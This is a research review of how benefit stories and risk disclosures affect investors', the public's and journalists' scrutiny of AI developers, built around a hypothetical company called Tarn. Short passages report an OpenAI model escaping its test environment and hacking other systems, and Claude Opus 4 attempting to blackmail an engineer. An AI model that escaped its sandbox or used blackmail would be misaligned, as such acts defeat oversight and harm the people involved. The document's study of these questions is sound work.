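An investor may also want to know who oversees a company's risks. Since 2010, US companies have had to describe their board's role in overseeing risk, but there are few rules about how they describe it. Some lawyers and consultants warned the SEC that detailed descriptions could give investors a false sense of comfort.

In her doctoral dissertation, *Examining the Effects of Varying Levels of Similar or Dissimilar Detail*, Demek (2014) asked 128 people with some investment experience to divide an imaginary $5,000 between two paper companies. Aspen Paper sold to American discount shops from its own plant. Larch International operated in three countries and faced more risks, such as changes in exchange rates and foreign regulation. Both companies had the same five board oversight practices and an outside rating of "Good" for risk management.

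The short and long versions differed only in the amount of detail. In the short version, the audit committee discussed risks with management and auditors "throughout the year". In the long version, it did so every quarter, received reports on individual risks and passed its findings to the full board. Participants read two short versions, two long ones, or one of each.

They generally preferred Aspen, the safer company. They thought its board was more involved and its leaders managed risk better, and they gave it more of the money. When Larch had the long description and Aspen the short one, these preferences reversed, and people put more money into Larch, the riskier company.

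Of these experiments, Demek's comes closest to safety practice, because Demek asked how well each company managed its risks. The result suggests that a developer could improve its rating by describing ordinary procedures at greater length. But the readers may not have been entirely wrong. A committee's promise to meet quarterly is firmer than a promise to meet "throughout the year", and an investor might reasonably prefer it.

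Detail also seems to have persuaded readers only when they could compare a long description with a short one. Two long descriptions were no more persuasive than two short ones, and in a preliminary test where 44 students each read one description, the long version was no more persuasive than the short one. Someone who reads a single developer's system card may therefore be less susceptible to this effect than a journalist comparing several. Demek kept the oversight the same, so we don't know whether her readers would have noticed if one board had actually done less.

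### A forecast with a disclaimer

An optimistic forecast followed by a warning puts a benefit story directly beside a risk disclosure. CPA Practice Advisor's *Forward-Looking Statements Still Mislead Investors, Despite Disclaimers* (2018) describes two experiments on this pairing by the accounting researchers Scott Asay and Jeffrey Hales.

In one experiment, 241 people valued an invented drinks company on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a press release in which the company admitted disappointing earnings and gave reasons to expect improvement. Half of the releases ended with a 120-word disclaimer against relying too much on the forecasts. People who saw the disclaimer rated the information as less reliable (4.86 out of 7, compared with 5.36), but they lowered their valuation of the company by about as much as people who hadn't seen it.

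In the other experiment, which was about blame, Asay and Hales asked 200 people to imagine that they had invested more because of the press release and lost a substantial amount. Some learned that the managers had probably known the forecasts were false or misleading. Among them, people who had seen a disclaimer felt less entitled to compensation than people who hadn't (3.86 versus 4.35 out of 7). The disclaimer made them less inclined to hold the company responsible, even for probable dishonesty, though it had done little to protect them from the loss.

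Something similar may happen in markets. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. That could be sensible, because investors who knew about the risk may have paid less for the shares. This explanation doesn't fit the drinks company's investors, because the disclaimer didn't change what they thought the company was worth.

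Risk disclosures could protect AI developers in the same way. A developer that has warned of catastrophe may face less anger after an accident than one that promised safety, regardless of what either did to prevent it. That effect would come from the warning alone, so to learn what the benefit story adds, researchers would have to keep the disclaimer and remove the forecast. Asay and Hales found that people valued a company more highly when its press release included optimistic forecasts. But good prospects are a legitimate reason to value a company more, so this result doesn't show that the forecasts impaired people's judgment.

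### A good social record and the price of a share

AI developers' benefit stories are mostly about the good they will do for the world, which is less obviously relevant to a share price. In *The unintended effect of Corporate Social Responsibility performance on investors' estimates of fundamental value*, Elliott, Jackson and colleagues (2014) tested whether a company's good works affect what investors think it is worth.

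The participants were 87 graduate business students who had used financial statements before. Accounting Today's *Investors Swayed by Corporate Social Responsibility Reputation* reports that each student first read a profile of an invented retailer's record on labour, the environment, and product quality and safety. Of the five groups, two read that the record was well above the industry average, two that it was well below, and one that it was average. One of the above-average groups and one of the below-average groups then answered questions assessing the record, while the other three groups skipped this step.

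All the students received the same financial information: three years of income statements, two balance sheets, and recent growth and profit figures alongside those of real retailers. They assessed the company's finances and entered forecasts for the next four years, which software converted into an estimated value per share.

| Social record | Did not assess it | Assessed it |
|---|---|---|
| Well above average | $25.92 | $20.82 |
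| Well below average | $19.14 | $21.12 |
| Difference | $6.78 | −$0.30 |

Students who had only read about the record valued the good company at $6.78 more per share than the bad one. The difference disappeared among students who had assessed the record. When asked what they would pay for shares out of a $10,000 inheritance, students who had read about the good record without assessing it also offered more.

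The students who had not assessed the record were also less aware of its influence, although it had influenced them more. Elliott and colleagues explain this with the theory of affect as information, which is closely related to the affect heuristic. According to the theory, people treat a feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging until something reminds them where the feeling came from. In an earlier experiment, people who answered a telephone survey on a rainy day said they were less satisfied with their lives than people who answered on a sunny day. The difference was smaller when the caller first mentioned the weather.

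A good social record could be worth money to a retailer, for example by preventing strikes and product recalls. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, accepts that the experiment can't show which estimates were right. But it is odd that the people who had thought least about the record valued it most highly. Each group had only about 17 students, so the exact dollar amounts are uncertain.

Guiral, Moon and colleagues (2019) later narrowed this finding. In *What Drives Investor Response to CSR Performance Reports?*, they found that investors relied on feeling in this way only when the social record was good and had little to do with the company's main business. Investors seem to have thought more carefully about bad records and about issues central to the business.

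This matters for AI developers because some of their benefit stories are more closely tied to the product than others. A forecast that AI will cure diseases is about the product itself, so investors may examine it rather than simply enjoy it. A gift to a hospital, or perhaps a trust with no financial stake, is further from the product and might produce more unexamined goodwill. But members of the public who read a launch post aren't valuing a company, and may not separate its core business from its good works at all.

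The experiment can't show whether assessing the record made the students more sensitive to evidence, because they all saw the same finances. Peecher believes that assessing it left their feelings unchanged but gave them some detachment. If so, the weight on feeling in the earlier formula fell and the weight on evidence rose, and somebody who has just assessed Tarn's claims about drugs might notice the missing retest more clearly. But the students may instead have subtracted a few dollars for the good record and added a few for the bad one, which would change the level without changing sensitivity.

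### What companies tell investors about AI

Warnings about AI have become common in companies' annual filings. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 US filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Only about a quarter mentioned AI in the section describing their business, and 26% mentioned it as a risk but not in that section.

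A close reading of 50 companies' AI risk statements found that the average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, such as new regulation, and 8 on competition, but only 5 on risks to society. None of the companies discussed dangerous capabilities or job losses from AI. The largest technology companies tended to attribute harm to misuse by others, and seldom to their own part in building the systems.

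British companies show a similar pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports. The share of reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. To count as substantive, a passage had to explain how the harm could come about and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. By that standard, only 4.3% of the 2025 reports were substantive. Most of the others named an area of risk, such as regulation, without describing what the company was doing about it. These percentages are approximate, because the model had trouble with finer distinctions and only one person labelled the passages used to check it.

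Information about control is missing, as one would expect from the legal incentives. Jaworski and Sutton mention fear of liability as one possible reason, and suggest that many boards may not yet have the processes or data to say anything more definite.

Accounts of actual harm are extremely rare. The model flagged harm in seven of the 9,821 reports, but Jaworski and Sutton read the passages themselves and found that only four reports described real incidents. They think the low count has more to do with where companies report incidents than with how often incidents happen.

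Allmendinger and colleagues started with 9,001 incidents in public databases and looked for the companies' filings. For 1,901 incidents, the company had filed reports both before and after. In half of these cases, neither the earlier filing nor the next one mentioned that type of risk. Companies reported the incident themselves in fewer than 2% of cases.

How well the filings covered a harm depended heavily on who suffered it. They covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false output, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or concentrated power. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Alphabet's filings warned of. The filings had no warning that corresponded to another incident that month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news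 sites by 60% to 80%.

The gap is closing for some risks. The share of incidents whose type never appeared in risk disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test was generous, since a general sentence about the company's AI often counted as a match. The sample also excluded private companies, which at the time included OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Losses to shareholders and harm to others

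An investor who reads that AI could cause a disaster wants to know what the disaster would cost the company. Suppose an accident with Tarn 2 would do $50 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that Tarn is worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $50 million a year. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they bear at most $10 million of that each year, and other people bear the remaining $40 million or more. If the drug business adds $20 million a year in profit, Tarn 2 is a good bet for shareholders, and they may be right to buy.

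The business story therefore answers the investor's question directly. Higher profits really do make up for a risk to one's own money, so investors who care less about a warning after reading about growth may be reasoning well. A regulator can't treat Tarn's profits as making up for harm to people who never bought its shares. (The patients' gains should count for something, but they need their own estimate.)

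Allmendinger and colleagues observe that companies present the benefits of AI as shared with society, while their filings describe the risks to investors. Anyone who weighs a founders' letter about curing diseases against the risk factors is therefore comparing benefits to everyone with losses to shareholders, which will make AI look better on balance than it is.

The findings on wording probably apply to judgments of AI developers better than the amounts people invested do, because they concern how people read. Readers of a system card could be just as slow to penalise vagueness, or just as impressed by a longer description of the same oversight. Most participants were amateurs investing imaginary money, so they were more like the public than like a regulator who can demand test results.

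Disclosure to investors can still benefit other people. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those operators had to report what had already happened in their mines, which companies rarely do for AI.

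## What happens when people are told about AI's benefits or its risks?

Drug advertisements and share prospectuses are only analogies for what AI developers publish, but several research teams have tested messages about AI itself. They mostly told one group about AI's benefits, another about its risks and a third nothing, so participants seldom read about both. Participants usually judged the technology, and hardly any judged how carefully a company tests it.

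### Energy saved and energy used

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested positive and negative texts about AI and energy on 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one short text. According to the positive text, AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with energy policies and low-carbon power. According to the negative text, putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. The researchers told some people that their text drew on a scientist's work and others that it drew on a news article.

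People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (harmful) to 100 (helpful). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative text lowered it by 29.4. When Brodeur and colleagues asked what the text claimed, the averages were above 70 for the positive versions and below −70 for the negative ones, so readers seem to have accepted only part of what they read.

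Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies moved much less. The control group averaged 41.7 on a scale of the same length, so most people probably favoured regulation already. Support was 4.2 points lower after the positive text (p = 0.069) and 5.4 points higher after the negative one (p = 0.027). The positive text moved support by about a fiftieth of the scale, compared with a tenth for beliefs about the environment. The p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test would double them to about 0.138 and 0.054, so neither change would be significant at the 5% level.

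The same text, about how AI could save energy in buildings, raised support for subsidising AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. It did not make people much more willing to let AI companies operate without interference.

The negative text also made readers more pessimistic about AI's impact on humanity (by 10.5 points) and on their own lives and work (by nearly 6 points each), though the last two changes were not robust when the researchers left out their control variables. The positive text had no significant effect on any of these three views, possibly because it concerned only energy use in buildings, while the negative text concerned AI in general. However, the positive text did increase people's willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points, although chatbots have little to do with energy use in buildings. A developer's story about drug discovery might similarly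 improve people's opinion of products unrelated to drug discovery.

Whether the source was a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Nobody read a text from a company, which matters because the tooth-whitener maker's donations improved its product's ratings only when someone other than the company reported them.

### A page of good news or bad news

An experiment published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025 used two more closely matched messages. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, all of whom read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing more. A second group read a 426-word mock news article titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", which covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. A third group read an article of about the same length that covered the same subjects pessimistically.

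On seven-point scales, the benefit article raised people's expectations of AI's impact on daily life by 0.40, and the risk article lowered them by 0.80. The belief that AI's benefits outweigh its risks rose by 0.24 after the benefit article and fell by 0.67 after the risk article. The researchers report the same two figures for support for developing AI further, so one pair may be a copying error.

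The researchers had also predicted that the benefit article would reduce support for federal regulation, but it didn't. The risk article increased that support by 0.21. The researchers also asked whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Agreement rose by 0.31 after the risk article and did not change significantly after the benefit article.

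Of the experiment's questions, this last one was the closest to safety practice, and the answers are mildly reassuring. Reading a page of cheerful material did not detectably weaken people's view that developers should look for problems before release. But people can firmly hold that principle and still be lenient when judging whether a particular company has followed it. A reader of Tarn's note might agree that companies must test their safeguards but not notice that Tarn hasn't tested its own.

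The comparison with the control group is also slightly uneven. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so the people left in the two article groups are more patient on average.

A message's length may also affect how much it changes people's views. In a 2021 experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, each message was a single sentence, such as that AI could solve many of the world's problems or that it could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the positive sentence, 55% after the negative one and 58% with neither. Tarn's one sentence about drug molecules might therefore have very little effect, while an essay or a 42-minute video could have more.

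### Why bad news moved people further

The risk messages had larger effects in both experiments, possibly because of negativity bias or because people had already heard about AI's benefits.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the second explanation. In November 2025, the researchers showed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos, which covered AI's productivity gains, its potential to replace workers, or neutral facts about AI companies. The job-loss video reduced managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average. The productivity video had no significant average effect, and the results rule out one larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

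More than 70% of these managers had felt positive about AI before watching anything. The productivity video did make managers whose teams used little AI more likely to argue for it, which would fit with good news persuading people who haven't heard it. Unfamiliarity may also partly explain why Brodeur's text on buildings had a large effect on beliefs.

The job-loss video also seems to have reduced the benefits that managers saw in AI about as much as it increased the risks they saw, a pattern that resembles the affect heuristic.

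| Experiment | What people rated | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI's effect on the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Stricter environmental rules for AI companies (−100 to 100) | −4.2, not significant | +5.4 |
| *Science Communication* experiment | AI's effect on daily life (1 to 7) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| *Science Communication* experiment | Importance of federal regulation (1 to 7) | No significant change | +0.21 |
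| Merritt and colleagues | Plans to adopt or argue for AI (standard deviations) | No significant change | −0.4 to −0.5 |

The effect of good news about AI may also depend on its subject. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) had 1,491 Americans read about recent advances in language, medicine and dating, which all involved AI for one group and did not for the other. People trusted the AI advances less, and the difference was smallest in medicine, where the AI example was an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images. Excitement was the most important factor behind the difference in medicine, while fear was the most important for language.

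If this holds more widely, AI developers who talk about health care have chosen a subject where people have relatively few objections to AI. The experiment doesn't show that medical stories raise trust in AI, because all the participants read about advances of some kind.

### Progress and risk in two German experiments

Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, ran two experiments in Germany that compared optimistic articles with worrying ones. Neither experiment had a neutral group, so a difference in trust could mean that the optimistic articles raised it, that the worrying ones lowered it, or both.

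In the first study, 862 people read a news-style article about research in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and usefulness to society, while the other emphasised uncertainty, possible harm and who would be accountable. The researchers also varied whether the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither.

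Among people who read no description of the chatbot as warm or precise, trust in the AI was 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale after the progress article. Trust was 0.03 points higher when the chatbot was described as warm and 0.05 points lower when it was described as precise. If the three groups were equally large, the average increase was about 0.14 points. Silva Luna and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that progress framing increased trust, but this was true of only the first group.

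The same figures are more relevant to scrutiny when grouped by which article people read. Describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points among people who read the risk article but made no difference among those who read the progress article. Optimism seems to have made readers less responsive to a description of the chatbot's quality. The researchers suggest that such descriptions reassure people who are worried and are redundant for people who aren't.

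This is a loss of sensitivity of a sort, but perhaps a harmless one. Calling a chatbot objective is not evidence that it is, so readers lose little by ignoring the word, though they would lose a lot by ignoring an outside retest of a safety filter. The experiment also compared an optimistic article with a worrying one, so the risk article may have made people unusually attentive to any reassurance, rather than the progress article making them less attentive.

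In the second experiment, 868 people read an optimistic or a worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then talked to a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article had no reliable direct effect on their trust in the chatbot (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.32). The optimistic version did reduce fear, which was linked to a tiny increase in trust of about 0.05. Perhaps people relied less on the article once they could judge the chatbot for themselves. Readers of a system card have no similar way to check a developer's safety practice.

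People who knew more about AI, used it more and liked it more gave higher ratings throughout, but the articles affected them about as much as they affected everyone else. They showed no sign of the resistance that experts showed in the wine experiment. However, the measure combines knowledge of AI with enthusiasm for it, and the two may have had opposite effects.

### Sixty-five good examples

In September 2026, the polling company Morning Consult showed 1,522 Americans 65 real examples of AI being useful. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%. The most persuasive examples included a tool that flagged more than 130,000 military veterans at risk and helped connect them to care, and another that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis. More than half of respondents said each of these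 examples made them trust AI more.

A rise of 14 points is large, but Scribner mentions no control group. People who have just considered dozens of examples and said that many increased their trust may feel obliged to give a higher answer at the end. A group that answered the trust question twice, with unrelated material in between, would show how much of the rise comes from repeating the question. A third survey a month later would show whether any of the rise lasts.

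The poll also didn't include information about risks, so it can't show whether trust would have reached 55% if people had also read about, say, a test in which an AI gave instructions for a toxic gas. The good examples might have softened the reaction to the failed test, or the test might have cancelled out their effect. The figures of 41% and 55% are consistent with either possibility.

Even a lasting rise in trust would not be evidence that people scrutinize AI developers less. Morning Consult asked about trust in AI generally, and a hospital tool that saves lives is a fair reason to think better of the technology. To measure scrutiny, it would have had to ask about a careful developer and a careless one, before and after giving the examples. If trust in both rose by 14 points, that would be only a level shift, because the gap between them would stay the same.

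Outside a survey, people see good examples of AI among many bad ones. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and that fewer people trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

### Does one concern push out another?

A benefit story might reduce scrutiny by drawing readers' attention away from the risks. Critics of AI companies have similarly argued that warnings of human extinction distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation.

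*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested that argument with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group saw five headlines about existential risks, another saw five about immediate risks, and a third saw five about benefits, all with short introductions. A control group saw no headlines.

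Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 points. In the second, they expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of 10, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was the largest.

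Worrying about one danger of AI therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about others. If anything, it may make them worry slightly more. But hope about AI could still reduce worry, and Hoes and Gilardi tested whether existential risks distract people from other dangers, not whether benefits do.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI, while most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This suggests that hope and worry can coexist across a country, though the hopeful and the worried may partly be different people. People can also worry about AI without examining a company's tests.

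### Trust in companies and support for oversight

Benefit stories could affect oversight indirectly if they made people trust AI companies, and if people who trust the companies see less need for rules. The first step is uncertain. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined the second using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. It measured trust by asking whether people trusted AI companies, whether they believed that the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether they thought that creators could control their AI.

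People who trusted the companies more were less likely to support slowing down AI. Bullock and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with a decrease of 0.27 standard deviations in support, after they controlled for demographics and for trust in government and in AI technology. The decrease was only 0.14 when they also controlled for perceived risk, so about half of the link may exist because people who trust the companies also think AI is less dangerous. The link between trust in the companies and opposition to outright bans was weaker (0.11) and disappeared after they controlled for perceived risk.

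A survey like this can't show which came first, trust in companies or opposition to regulation. People who dislike regulation may decide to trust companies because that fits their politics. But if trust does reduce support for slowing AI, and a benefit story raises trust by 0.3 standard deviations, that support would fall by 0.3 × 0.27, or about 0.08 standard deviations. An experiment could easily miss a change that small, so it is compatible with the null result for regulation in the *Science Communication* experiment.

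By contrast, people who trusted government more were more likely to support slowing AI, presumably because they expected officials to do it competently. Someone could therefore oppose a rule for Tarn because they distrust government, even if they don't think well of Tarn.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

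Because support is already near 90%, further warnings can hardly raise it, but a benefit story could lower it considerably. General support is therefore a poor measure of how much good risk disclosures do. It is also a poor measure of scrutiny, since people can want independent standards without knowing whether a given company would meet them.

### Do people believe companies' warnings?

A risk disclosure can balance a benefit story only if readers take it seriously. In *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, Landymore (2026) reports a Politico poll indicating that most Americans believe AI leaders when they warn that their technology could destroy humanity.

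People who believe a warning about AI don't necessarily trust the person giving it. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll · May 2026* (2026), Elon Musk's warnings about AI persuaded many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger. Respondents who held both views judged the warning separately from Musk himself, whereas the affect heuristic and the halo effect tend to merge the two judgments. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) similarly describes surveys in Europe and the United States in which distrust of AI extended to the executives promoting it.

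Focus group results are more mixed. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on groups of conservative and liberal men and women who listened to scripts about AI and registered their reactions. In July, the script for safety rules cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

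For the August groups, Engagious used an actual incident instead of the executives. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Risks that had seemed far-fetched in July now seemed plausible to both political camps.

Likelihood ratios can explain the difference. An executive could warn of catastrophe whether or not the danger was real, but a break-in is hard to explain if AI systems stay under control. Developers' general warnings may therefore counter a benefit story less than specific accounts of what went wrong, such as Anthropic's disclosure to investors about its four models.

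The August script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Without figures or random assignment, nobody can say how much of the change came from the incident. Engagious didn't name a sponsor, and the scripts were evidently meant to find a persuasive case for safety rules.

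Participants in the groups also disbelieved many of the most ambitious claims in an opposing, optimistic script, including those about rapid gains in health and longevity. Their disbelief could limit any effect of predicting the end of cancer within a decade, though they heard the claims as one side of a political argument. In the July groups, people supported the proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is typical, a benefit story could reduce fear of AI without reducing support for oversight.

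Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) describes how executives' warnings about AI can promote it, because a technology that might endanger everyone must be powerful. But the warnings may backfire if frightened voters demand regulation or customers hesitate to buy. Such a risk disclosure is already partly a benefit narrative, so adding a story about cures might change readers' opinions less than expected.

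### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have given people both a benefit story and a risk disclosure from one AI developer while varying the developer's safety practice, although a marketing or communication journal may contain one. According to the *Science Communication* paper, few studies have shown people positive and negative messages about AI together, even without varying a company's conduct.

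The closest study is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey on whether AI could have experiences of its own. Respondents imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had such experiences. Some learned that the project had safeguards, some learned that it had none, and others learned nothing about safeguards. They then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

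That experiment varied a company's practice but included no benefit story, and it measured support for a project rather than how well people thought the company managed the danger. Its design is still useful because it separates having no safeguards from not mentioning them. Readers may assume that a company has taken precautions unless told otherwise. If so, they would forgive Tarn's silence about a retest much more readily than a statement that Tarn did not do one, even without a benefit story.

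An experiment on pairing would add the benefit story as a second factor. Each participant would read one of four versions of Tarn's note, assigned at random:

| | Weak practice | Strong practice |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit story | A: failed test, filter added | B: failed test, filter added, outside retest published |
| Benefit story | C: same as A, with the drug sentence | D: same as B, with the drug sentence |

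Participants would then rate Tarn's safety practice out of 100. The result of interest is the interaction, which is the change in the gap between strong and weak practice when the benefit story is present:

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

A negative result means that the story dulled scrutiny. A result near zero, with higher ratings for both C and D, means a level shift. A positive result would mean that the story sharpened scrutiny, perhaps because it made readers suspicious.

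Interactions take many people to measure. The four averages each have some random error, and the calculation combines all four errors. If ratings within a group typically vary by s points (their standard deviation) and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of d points at the usual 5% level, the number of people they need for each version is about:

n = (2.8 × 2 × s / d)²

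Suppose that s is 25. To detect an interaction of 14 points, as in the earlier illustration, researchers would need 100 people for each version, or 400 in all. For an interaction of 5 points, they would need 784 for each version, or 3,136 in all. Detecting a level shift of the same size would take a quarter as many people. Benefit messages have had small effects on attitudes to regulation, so planning for 5 points would be safer than planning for 14. With the larger sample, an estimate of zero would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, which is precise enough to rule out a severe loss of scrutiny.

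The drug sentence makes versions C and D longer, and any extra material might weaken the effect of the test results on readers. A third pair of versions with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as one about Tarn's offices, would show whether benefits have an effect of their own. Readers may also respond differently when Tarn doesn't mention a retest than when it says it did none, so the researchers could test these two kinds of weak practice separately.

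Ratings of Tarn's practice shouldn't be the only outcome measured. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) includes survey questions on how effective safety testing is, which researchers could adapt to one company. General trust is a less suitable measure. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), for instance, warnings made chatbot users more critical of individual answers but left their overall trust in chatbots largely intact. It would be more practical to ask participants which further document they would demand from Tarn before allowing the release. Participants who are paying attention to safety practice should ask for the retest if it is missing and for something else if it has been provided.

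Finally, the researchers should keep people who skimmed the note, including those who can't remember whether Tarn repeated its test. A benefit story may reduce scrutiny by causing readers to miss that detail, so excluding them could remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

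## Do journalists and regulators read these documents differently from the public?

The experiments on AI messages mostly tested ordinary adults, few of whom will ever open a system card. Journalists and regulators read such documents for their work, and what they notice affects everyone else. Most people would hear about Tarn's failed test only if a reporter wrote about it, and a regulator may be able to make Tarn repeat the test. Researchers have studied how journalists use health press releases and how officials and scientists judge evidence and risk, but hardly any of this work concerns AI.

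### From the press release to the newspaper

A medical press release differs from a journal article in roughly the way a launch post differs from a system card. It is shorter, easier to read and written to attract attention. In *Influence of medical journal press releases*, Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2012) examined 343 newspaper stories about 100 articles from five leading medical journals. They recorded whether each story gave certain basic facts, and whether the journal's press release had done so.

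| What the newspaper story included | Press release included it | Press release left it out | No press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of a beneficial treatment | 68% | 24% | 36% |
| Limitations of the research | 48% | 16% | 21% |
| Main result as an absolute risk | 53% | 9% | 20% |

Reporters could have found much of this in the article's abstract, but they relied more on the press release. Of the 240 stories that gave a number for the result, 26% used one found only in the press release, and 7% used one found only in the abstract.

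The figures for harms are imprecise. Stories were 2.8 times as likely to mention harms if the press release did, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 7.4. The study is also observational, although the results hardly changed when Schwartz and colleagues allowed for differences between journals.

On 12 of the 13 measures, stories did worse after a press release that left the information out than when the journal issued no press release. Most of these differences were too small to be reliable individually. If the pattern holds for AI, a launch post that covers only benefits could leave newspaper readers knowing less about the risks than if the developer had published the system card alone.

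The row on harms is also relevant to pairing benefits with risks. All the treatments in it were supposed to be beneficial, so it roughly compares press releases that gave only the benefits with press releases that also gave the harms. Stories mentioned harms far more often when the press release did. For newspaper readers, then, putting benefits and risks in the same document may be better than leaving the risks to a longer one.

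Some harms get into the news anyway, as Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts did. But a model trying to blackmail an engineer is much more newsworthy than one giving 7 bad answers in 200.

### Where exaggeration comes from

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the research papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, for example by saying that wine causes stress when the paper reported only a correlation. Between 33% and 40% of press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim.

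| Type of exaggeration | News stories, if the press release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated press releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Of the releases that exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of those that didn't, a difference that chance could explain.

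Journalists may add more exaggeration of their own than these figures suggest. Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019), in *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases*, studied universities in five countries and found that 52% of stories overstated a relationship even when the press release had not. Reporters also tended to leave out who funded the study. Of the press releases that led to coverage, 59% named the funder, but only 7% of the stories did. People in the tooth-whitener experiment discounted good news when it came from the company selling the product, which readers can't do if the story leaves out where the news came from.

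Emphasis on benefits often starts with the scientists. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for "spin", which they defined as reporting that emphasises a treatment's benefits, intentionally or not. They followed 41 trials from the abstract through the press release to the news. Seventeen abstracts contained spin, and for 16 of them both the press release and the news story repeated it. Only three of the other 24 trials had spin added in the press release.

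Yavchitz and colleagues also had assessors judge 70 treatments, using only the full article or only the press release. The assessors judged 38 beneficial, 18 neutral and 14 not beneficial from the articles, and 55, 2 and 13 from the press releases. The number judged not beneficial hardly changed, but nearly all the unclear results looked like successes in the press releases. Tarn's untested filter is also an unclear result, so this study comes closer than most evidence on press releases to showing a loss of sensitivity. The assessors were also reading carefully, which few newspaper readers do.

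### Do caveats survive?

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with nine British press offices. The researchers suggested changes to 312 press releases before publication, then collected 2,257 resulting news stories. For some releases, they suggested more cautious headlines and main claims where the evidence was only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding an explicit statement of whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got a trivial change of wording.

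The trial's effects were small. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers tried to correct the claims, and 52% when they did not. Explicit statements about cause and effect appeared in 15% of stories, compared with 10%, which was not a reliable difference. But press offices could reject the suggestions, and many press releases in the control group were already cautious, so the groups differed less than Adams and colleagues had planned.

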